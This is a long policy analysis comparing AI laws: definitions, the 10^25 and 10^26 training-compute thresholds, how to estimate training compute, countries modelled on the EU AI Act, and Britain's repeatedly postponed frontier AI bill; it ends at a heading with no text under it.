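Official guidance can lead jurisdictions to apply matching definitions differently. The Commission's guidelines exclude several kinds of program that plainly produce outputs from inputs. These include machine learning that only speeds up an established calculation, such as a model that approximates cloud physics in a weather simulation, and simple predictors, such as one that forecasts a shop's demand from past averages. The Commission concedes that some excluded systems can infer, but argues that they do not go beyond "basic data processing".

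Two readings of the same definition can disagree on whether a chess program is AI. The guidelines exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, worked in roughly this way, but the OECD's *What is AI?* uses it as an example of symbolic AI, in which people supply the knowledge and the system reasons with it. Elsewhere, the guidelines list search methods and expert systems among AI techniques, so they may not be consistent.

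Whether a program counts as AI matters more when a bank uses it to score loan applicants than when it plays chess, because credit scoring is a high-risk use under the EU Act. A bank might score applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. The guidelines exclude logistic regression in a passage about mathematical optimisation, but it is unclear whether the exclusion extends to scoring people. The bank would have a reason to argue that it does. A country with the same definition but no such guidance might well treat the scoring model as AI.

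The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The OECD expected some narrowing and notes that particular contexts may need additional criteria. The Council of Europe is stricter. Its explanatory report allows countries to specify the treaty's definition further in their own law, but not to limit its scope.

Disputes of this kind hardly affect frontier models, which are AI under any of these definitions. The amount of computation used in training determines whether the strictest duties apply to them.

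### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their safety tests and the security of their weights. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Neither threshold was meant to be a permanent standard, but within a year Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that 10^26 had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny".

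California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, combined the 10^26 figure with a second test, a training cost above $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure, dropped the cost test, and applied its full duties only to developers that met the revenue test.

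New York's original bill had the same pair of tests as SB 1047, so its threshold probably matched California's because both states drew on earlier American texts. The federal order, SB 1047 and SB 53 also all use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which independent drafters would be unlikely to share. None of the three state acts kept the lower threshold for biological models.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold of 10^26 operations survived in state law, and Illinois adopted it in 2026. In Congress, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would apply to systems above the same threshold, and the draft Great American AI Act builds on the state template.

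Korea's decree appears to require more than compute above 10^26. It adds that the system must use the most advanced technology and that its risks must be capable of broadly affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. Korean officials may have followed the American figure, but the match is weak evidence of that because 10^26 is a round power of ten.

### Why the EU chose 10^25

The EU Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Negotiators needed a threshold that the best models of late 2023 would exceed. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best known of these, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Belfield. The Commission said at the time that the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

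The American order set its threshold above the compute used in any known training run to give the government notice of the next generation of models, whereas the EU wanted to impose duties on the generation already on sale. The tenfold gap between the thresholds thus reflects different purposes more than a disagreement about which models are dangerous.

The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the American state laws, a model at or below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model. In the EU, crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the criteria the Commission can use, including the size of the training data, results on capability tests and whether the model has at least 10,000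 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

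A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and just over a third of California's. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while none of the three state laws would treat it as a frontier model. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to cross 10^26 with the same number of parameters.

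The estimate should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which may be a fraction of its total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller figure gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Using all 671 billion would give a figure 18 times too high and put the model well above the EU's threshold.

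The laws also differ in which computation they count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. If the developer in the example spent another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the model would become a frontier model in California. The preamble to the EU Act also includes such training, along with the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations. So even if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, a model could still exceed the threshold in only one of the two jurisdictions.

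### One number, different duties

Sharing a threshold settles which models deserve attention, but not what their developers must do.

| Instrument | Threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and incident reporting | In force |
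| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, means of shutting the model down, yearly audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California, New York and Illinois acts | 10^26 | Incident reports and basic disclosures; safety framework only above $500 million in revenue | California's in force; the others start on 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Federal evaluation before deployment | Introduced in September 2025 |
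| South Korea's act and decree | 10^26, with further conditions | Risk assessment and management, with results sent to the science minister | In force |

In California, a company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. The EU has no comparable revenue test, so the same company has all the duties for systemic-risk models. In Korea, the company must send its risk assessment to a minister if the model meets the decree's other conditions. The highest fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, about $21,000 in the Future of Privacy Forum's conversion, and it applies only to certain violations.

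Even with an aligned threshold, the duties would still address different harms. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report research finding that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in EU law.

### Why the number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. If the compute needed for a particular ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026, and a law that still used the original figure would not cover a model trained with that amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, although it was trained with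 less than a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins.

Developers can also use compute when people run a model, for example by letting it reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses this extra compute. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured, but the direction is right, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in ability. None of the threshold regimes the paper examines bases duties on the compute used to run a model.

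Meanwhile, developers have been training models with more compute. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, which OpenAI released four years earlier, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models every year, while still missing some capable models that were trained with less compute.

These trends make it unclear whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold. If the purpose is to supervise only the few most advanced models, as Belfield assumed, they should raise it as budgets grow. If the purpose is to catch any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. Two governments that share a threshold today could therefore move it in opposite directions if their purposes differ, even if both update it sensibly.

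### Who can change the threshold

The Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that this does not need full approval by the European Parliament, although under the EU's general rules Parliament or the member states can still object. The AI Act sets no formula for adjusting the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Korea's government can change its threshold by amending the decree.

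The American states are slower to change the compute threshold because their agencies can only recommend a new one for the legislature to pass. SB 1047 would have let a California agency change the threshold itself starting in 2027.

If the Commission adopted the proposed threshold of 10^26, the EU's threshold would match the states'. The example model at 3.6 × 10^25 would then no longer trigger the EU's presumption, and no state law would cover it either. If California later raised its threshold to 10^27, a model at 3 × 10^26 would be a frontier model in New York and Illinois but not in California. Each change might be reasonable on its own, but developers would again have to check several thresholds.

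A legislature could avoid this by referring to another jurisdiction's current threshold instead of copying the number, but foreign officials would then decide which companies its law covers, which many legislators would find hard to accept. As a less drastic option, each government could review its number on the same date and publish its reasons before changing it, though none of these laws requires that.

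### Whether an imperfect threshold is worth sharing

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute while planning a training run, but can measure a model's abilities only after at least some of the training. Legislators who want precautions during training therefore need a test that works before training starts. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and few companies can afford runs above 10^26 operations. By contrast, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A regulator that set its threshold that low would have far more developers to supervise.

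If jurisdictions also share the threshold, a company can do one calculation to find out which laws apply, and regulators can exchange information about the same group of models. A country that wants to attract developers also has less scope to compete by quietly setting a higher threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, are more sceptical of compute thresholds. They point out that compute is a poor measure of how widely people use a model, and that the amount needed varies greatly between models for text, images and other data. They conclude that legislators should not use compute thresholds alone, and that these may work best as an easy first filter before closer scrutiny. That scrutiny might involve capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in tests, though Bommasani and colleagues warn that it is not yet settled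 which tests are reliable.

SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It filters first by compute, but then applies the full duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. The report had cautioned against generic tests of company size, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. A revenue test is a reasonable way to protect start-ups, but it doesn't help identify dangerous models.

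A shared number also doesn't help much if each developer reports its own total and nobody can check it. Companies that rent out computing power could in principle confirm how much a developer used, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction it examines has an independent technical way to check reported figures, or to detect a developer that splits its training across reporting boundaries. Bommasani and colleagues cite experience in New York, where letting companies decide for themselves whether an AI rule covered them led to widespread non-compliance.

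A shared threshold would also remove a safeguard that different thresholds provide by accident. A developer that stays just below 10^26 to avoid the state laws is currently still well above the EU's threshold. If every jurisdiction used 10^26, that developer would avoid all of their laws, unless the Commission designated its model individually.

A shared threshold seems useful as a first filter, provided that regulators can also designate models below it, as the EU's can. Regulators in the American states have no such power. Giving it to them would probably do more for safety than persuading the EU to adopt the states' threshold, and agreeing on which operations count toward the threshold would do more for consistency.

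## National AI laws modelled on the EU's

A legislature can copy the design of a whole AI law as well as its definitions and thresholds. The EU hoped others would copy its AI Act. When the member states' governments approved the Act in 2024, they announced that it "can set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) treats this phrase as typical of how the EU sees its role.

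Few countries have modelled their AI laws on the EU's. In 2025 CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks and that Peru had two similar laws, but Canada's bill had already lapsed. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since passed AI laws, but South Korea's act is the more useful comparison because, like the EU's, it includes duties for the largest models.

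### South Korea took the categories but not the penalties

Like the EU, South Korea puts most of its duties on AI used in sensitive areas, and its AI Basic Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison and CEPA's account.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Eight practices, including social scoring | None |
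| Main regulated class | "High-risk" AI: safety parts of certain products, and uses in eight listed areas | "High-impact" AI: ten listed areas, which the government can extend by decree |
| Duties for that class | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Risk management, explanation of results, user protection, human supervision, record-keeping |
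| Check before sale | Assessment of conformity with the rules, in some cases by a third party | The company's own risk review; outside certification is optional |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won |

The EU's and South Korea's lists of sensitive areas overlap a good deal. Both cover hiring, lending, education and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. But South Korea left out most of what makes the EU's law expensive to comply with or break. The EU's €35 million fine is more than 1,700 times the highest Korean fine, which a large developer would hardly notice. According to CEPA, Korean officials can also order a company to fix a system already on the market, and that power probably matters more than the fines.

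South Korea seems to have wanted the EU's way of sorting risks without imposing the EU's costs on its own industry, though this is an inference from the act's text and not the drafters' own explanation. The act's full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation, and it gives development at least as much space as trust. The Future of Privacy Forum lists provisions on research funding, start-ups, training data and data centres.

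Of the national laws in Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions, the Korean act is the closest to the EU's on frontier models. Only the EU and South Korea combine a compute threshold with a power to designate models, although South Korea's threshold is ten times higher. Developers of models above that threshold must assess risks, but the Korean act doesn't name the catastrophic risks they should look for. The EU's Code of Practice lists such risks, including help with building weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI.

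### Brazil's bill is stuck in the lower house

Brazil's 2020 data protection law drew on the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law. Its AI bill, which dates from May 2023, sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does, and would place duties on the companies that provide them. The Senate passed the bill in late 2024. By then, according to CEPA, industry pressure had weakened some of the rules on high-risk systems.

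Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has repeatedly delayed its vote on the AI bill. In June 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first. Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate, so an early agreement would save time. A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the October elections. At the start of October, the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

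Brazil already has binding AI rules from sources other than the bill. The council that governs its courts requires audits of the AI that judges use, and its electoral court restricts synthetic campaign material. Together with a criminal statute, these rules give Brazil more binding provisions on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction in the study by Schwab and colleagues except the EU. None of them requires developers to assess or test their models. If the bill fails, Brazil will still regulate AI in some detail, but its rules will draw little from the EU's Act.

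### Canada, Chile and Peru

Canada's amendments of November 2023 were meant to align its AI bill with the rules of its main trading partners. Besides changing the definition of AI, they named classes of "high-impact" systems, including AI used in hiring and policing. The original bill had left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. The change brought the bill closer to the EU's list of high-risk systems, but the bill still had no EU-style list of banned uses.

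The government was aligning its bill with a text that could still change, because EU negotiators only agreed on the AI Act the following month. The bill later lapsed for reasons unrelated to how well it matched the EU's text.

Canada has since turned to building expertise, and in its 2026 strategy it promises to expand the national institute that evaluates AI. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help companies commercialise the technology. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

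Chile went further towards copying the EU's text. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* uses Chile as its example of a legislature emulating much of the Act. One of the Chilean experts consulted by Schwab and colleagues described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the EU Act, and recalled that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill, and the experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

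Chile's consumer agency had some success merely by recommending that companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

Peru has legislated more readily than either country, but to less effect. CEPA counted seventeen bills in addition to Peru's two laws, and reported that analysts doubted whether anyone could enforce them. Schwab and colleagues found only prohibitions among Peru's rules on general-purpose AI. Peru does not require anyone to assess or evaluate a model.

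Kenya and Nigeria are also considering bills with mandatory duties for AI providers. Schwab and colleagues note that some of the most demanding drafts come from countries with small AI industries, while countries with larger ones tend to prefer voluntary rules. They leave open whether industry size and strictness are connected. A government with few AI companies has less to lose from strict rules, but it has less influence over the foreign companies it wants to regulate.

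*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, argues that such countries should not copy the EU at all. ITIF calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that laws modelled on the GDPR have imposed high costs on innovation in developing countries. The warning is reasonable for rules that cover every small company that uses AI, but it applies much less to duties on frontier developers, because none of these countries has a frontier developer.

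### Countries that have to adopt EU law

Some countries will align their laws with the Act because they have to. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area, which gives them access to the EU's single market in return for adopting the laws that govern it. CEPA reports that Norway is incorporating the Act into its own legislation. Countries that want to join the EU, such as Serbia, also have to adopt its laws. All these countries' AI rules will probably be far closer to the EU's than South Korea's are, but the similarity won't show that they found the Act worth copying, so any count of its imitators should exclude them.

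Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area, so it could choose whether to adopt the Act. It rejected the Act's approach and plans to carry out the Council of Europe's AI treaty through small changes to existing laws, while staying compatible enough with the EU to avoid penalising Swiss companies. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues said Switzerland lacks its own AI rules because it relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must obey the Act anyway, so copying it would mainly add costs for companies that don't sell there.

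### How Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions

Individual cases can mislead because researchers tend to notice the countries that pass laws. Schwab and colleagues systematically examined the EU and nineteen countries and territories that host no frontier developer. They counted a jurisdiction as a host if a company based there had trained a model above the compute threshold in California's SB 53. This criterion excludes the United States and China but keeps France and Canada, whose leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, are estimated to have trained their models with less compute than the threshold.

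Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026. They admitted a law, guideline or strategy if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such AI. In the 101 documents that qualified, they looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
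- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches
- reporting of serious incidents.

The researchers usually made one record for each section of a document. Each record shows who bears the duty, the document's legal status and how firmly it is worded, so a "must" in a voluntary guideline does not count as law. An AI model proposed many of the entries, and a researcher checked each against the original text. They also recorded when a completed search of an area found nothing. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

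Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of these, with 26 and 18, followed by the United Kingdom with 12 and South Korea with 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none in binding law.

These counts measure how densely a jurisdiction has regulated an area rather than how strictly, since a long law split into many sections scores higher than a short one. Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the EU's Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Neither problem explains why half the sample has no binding provisions.

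On evaluation, the paper's abstract reports that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers, but the body counts two such duties, in Article 55 of the EU's Act and Article 30 of South Korea's. The abstract is probably closer to the truth, because Article 30 deals with verification and certification, and CEPA describes outside certification in South Korea as optional. Korean developers above the compute threshold do have a binding duty to assess risks, but this is different from the EU's requirement for adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

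### Similar subjects, different legal force

Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions converge on which subjects they address and in what terms, but diverge on whether anyone must comply and what happens if they don't. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have something on all four areas, and only South Africa has nothing. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas but have no binding provisions.

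For example, the study found 136 provisions on evaluation across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. In 90 of the 136, the organisation can or must evaluate itself. Most of the documents that call for safety testing don't specify what would count as failing. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to act on the results.

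Governments can address the same danger with rules that have little in common. Four of the jurisdictions address loss of control over AI, but a company could satisfy any one jurisdiction's provisions without making progress on the others. The United Arab Emirates advises developers in its ethics guidance that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about kill switches. Under India's guidelines, humans should approve critical actions. Under the EU's Code, developers commit not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

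The study also found that governments have mostly copied the part of the Act that matters least for frontier models. Outside South Korea, they have adopted the EU's high-risk class, which depends on what an AI system is used for. None has adopted the EU's class of general-purpose models by name. The EU has postponed the deadlines for its high-risk rules, so a country that enacted them promptly could enforce them before the EU does.

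The way these laws define general-purpose AI would complicate any later attempt to synchronise them. Fifteen of the seventeen jurisdictions that define the term do so by describing the technology or the content it produces. To reconcile two different descriptions, officials have to compare the wording and then how each regulator interprets it, whereas a difference in compute thresholds can be removed by changing one country's number. Schwab and colleagues think that tighter shared definitions would do more for convergence than any single new law.

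The 22% figure probably understates how much pressure companies feel. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. But this pressure works because the body issuing the guidance already supervises the company or buys from it, so it reaches banks and government suppliers much more readily than a developer in San Francisco.

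Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument by Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, that these countries' laws can do little to constrain frontier development and that they should concentrate on how people use AI instead. Most of the countries already do, so the researchers treat rules on use as a different design rather than a failed copy of the EU's. The drawback is that a regulator can enforce a rule on use only after somebody has broken it, whereas it can test a model's capabilities before release.

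### Can developers comply in Europe alone?

EU rules can also spread without other legislatures copying them, when companies apply them worldwide. This happened with privacy rules. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, multinational companies mostly found it more efficient to adopt GDPR-style standards across their operations than to manage different rules in different countries.

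Crum sets out the conditions for the "Brussels effect", following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who popularised the term. The EU needs a large market and the capacity to regulate it. Companies must be unable to move their business elsewhere easily. The product must also be non-divisible, meaning that a separate version for Europe would cost more than applying EU rules everywhere.

Whether AI meets the last condition is disputed. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that can prepare its safety documents either for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators will also accept. In a later article, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that preparing them for Europe alone is cheap. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker set for other markets. By contrast,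 an AI developer that has already paid to build a model can sell it everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

The opposing view builds on that exception. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, whose argument Schwab and colleagues also summarise, points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so the Code becomes a global baseline for companies that sign it. Others expected a similar effect when the Code came out in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would make frontier companies' practices safer,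 and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might indicate the norms that would shape expectations worldwide.

Both views are right about some of the duties. A developer that secures a model's weights against theft to satisfy the Code protects people everywhere, because a stolen copy is equally dangerous wherever the thief uses it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to confine to Europe, since the developer knows what they revealed about the model in every market.

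Developers can easily limit other measures to Europe. Many safeguards are filters that run alongside the model and block certain requests, and a developer could switch these on only for European users. Reporting is even easier to limit, because a company can send the AI Office a detailed account of a model's risks without sending Brazil anything. A country that relies on the Code instead of its own law may therefore get a safer model, but it gets no information about that model and no power to act if the developer stops complying.

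Companies can also avoid the EU's rules by releasing a model late in Europe or not at all. A company that never signed the Code has made no commitment to follow it anywhere. The Act still applies to such a company, but the Act's requirements are much less detailed than the Code's.

There is some evidence that the Act influences companies outside its reach. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported research finding that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. This shows that companies treat the Act as a reference point, but citing a law is much easier than complying with it, and the finding doesn't show how many of them changed their products.

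### The Act as one experiment among several

Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right way to think about AI law. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and each tries its own approach while copying what seems to work elsewhere. On this view, the EU's Act is one experiment among several, and the EU should expect to adopt ideas from other countries as well as influence them.

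Crum's main reason is that AI is more uncertain than the subjects the EU has regulated successfully before. Privacy law, for example, could build on rules that predated the internet, but legislators have much less experience with the risks of AI. He also finds that the Act mostly sets out procedures and leaves much of the substance for later. That makes sense for an experiment but is awkward for a global standard, because a country that copies the text gets the procedures without much of the substance.

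CEPA reports more practical explanations for why so few countries have copied the Act. One scholar finds it too complex because it combines product-safety checks, protection of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single law. Others note that the EU acted before international bodies had finished their work. The Act also imposes many of its costs before a product goes on sale, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release products first and monitor afterwards. Many governments also expect AI to bring more benefits than risks, whereas they never saw privacy violations that way.

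Forecasters disagreed from the start about how much influence the EU's AI Act would have abroad. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written in 2022 when the Act was still a proposal, predicted that it would have important effects on world markets but that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive global standard. That forecast has held up well. *AI regulation*, which models the choices of competing governments as a game, predicts fragmentation with occasional brief periods of cooperation, because too much is at stake for countries to let a foreign power write their rules.

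Crum's theory fits South Korea, which kept some of the EU's categories and replaced its penalties. It fits Chile less well, because the government there copied the EU's law closely and then lost support at home. The theory also assumes that governments can learn from one another's results, but there are few so far. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the Act's wider enforcement regime started only in August 2026. A serious accident could also change governments' minds quickly, as CEPA points out, because the Act would then be the most complete text available to copy. If Brazil's deputies delay their vote into the second half of 2027, they will be able to see how the EU's first year of enforcement went.

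## Britain's postponed AI bill and Europe's delayed deadlines

Brazil's deputies could learn from waiting, but governments also wait because a country that imposes a duty before its rivals do may lose investment or get new models later than they do. A government that delays its own law until others act is aligning the timing of its rules, even though no legal text shows it.

Britain and the EU both delayed AI rules between 2024 and 2026. British ministers repeatedly postponed a bill on frontier models and have still not published one. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models on schedule but delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Britain's delay looks more like deliberate alignment than the EU's does, though there is little evidence about Britain's motive.

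### A short bill on testing

In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, voluntarily agreed to let governments evaluate their frontier models before release. According to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, Labour promised "binding regulation" in its manifesto for the 2024 election, which it won.

The bill ministers planned at the time was narrow. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that it would have required companies to hand over large models for testing by the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier AI. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) describes this as giving legal force to the 2023 agreements. The bill would therefore have required little of those nine companies beyond what they had already promised, but they could no longer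 have withdrawn from those commitments.

Ministers were vague from the start about when an AI bill would appear. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, proposed binding measures on AI. But the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the speech named no AI bill. Ministers privately aimed to publish one before Christmas. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised legislation within a year, and in December he seemed to tell MPs that the bill was well advanced. Two months later the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment".

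### Did ministers wait for Trump?

On 24 February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Three unnamed Labour sources said it would not appear before the summer. The article gives separate accounts from two sources, and only one blames Trump. That source said ministers had prepared a version months earlier but were now reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The other said only that the bill was in the background and that no firm proposals existed.

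The government did not mention the United States in its official explanation. A spokesperson told The Guardian that the government was still committed to legislation, was refining its proposals and would consult the public. Jackson reports that by March the department was also saying its proposals would "incentivise innovation and investment".

Other events that month fit the sources' account. At a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that 66 other countries endorsed. The British government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) linked the delay to "broader geopolitical dynamics". Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee,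 said the committee had asked Vallance whether the bill was missing because of American criticism of Europe's approach. Members of the governing party evidently suspected this, but her question doesn't show what ministers had decided.

If the unnamed sources are right, ministers were mainly competing for investment, and Washington mattered because it set the level of regulation Britain had to compete with. This is alignment of a kind, but not regulatory synchronisation in the strict sense. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order without replacing it with another rule on frontier models, so Britain had no American date or definition to match. The postponement also produced no legal text, so there is no drafting history to show intent.

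Ministers did not align with the United States as a whole either, because California passed SB 53 seven months after The Guardian's report. From January 2027, the EU, South Korea and three American states will all have binding duties for frontier developers, and Britain will have none unless Parliament acts first. Several leading developers are in California, so if ministers wanted British rules to stay close to those developers face at home, waiting has had the opposite effect.

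### Copyright and a change of argument

The next delay had a more domestic explanation. Ministers now wanted a single law on both safety and copyright, according to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (June 2025). Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* put the delay at a year or more.

Ministers had spent the spring in a dispute over whether AI companies could train models on creative work without permission, a practice opposed by artists including Paul McCartney and Elton John. Adding copyright to the bill made a fairly simple testing duty depend on settling that much harder argument. Trump's election doesn't explain the decision to add it, although ministers who wanted more time for other reasons may have found that decision convenient.

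The comprehensive bill did not appear either. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI further. One of the bills would let companies test new products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules.

By then ministers were arguing that Britain might not need an AI bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript of a February hearing, records Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, saying that existing laws on privacy and equality already apply to AI and that "static forms of regulation" may suit it badly. A committee member asked about rumours that a technology deal with the United States was drawing Britain away from other partners. Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" but pointed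 to recent meetings with ministers from several other countries. The question was about diplomacy, so his answer is little evidence of why the bill had stalled.

Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said in the autumn there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres to build it and because its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. A lawyer Breese quotes thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also misses the purpose of the 2024 plan. Ministers wanted to test the models people in Britain use, and companies train nearly all of those abroad.

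### Burnham puts international principles first

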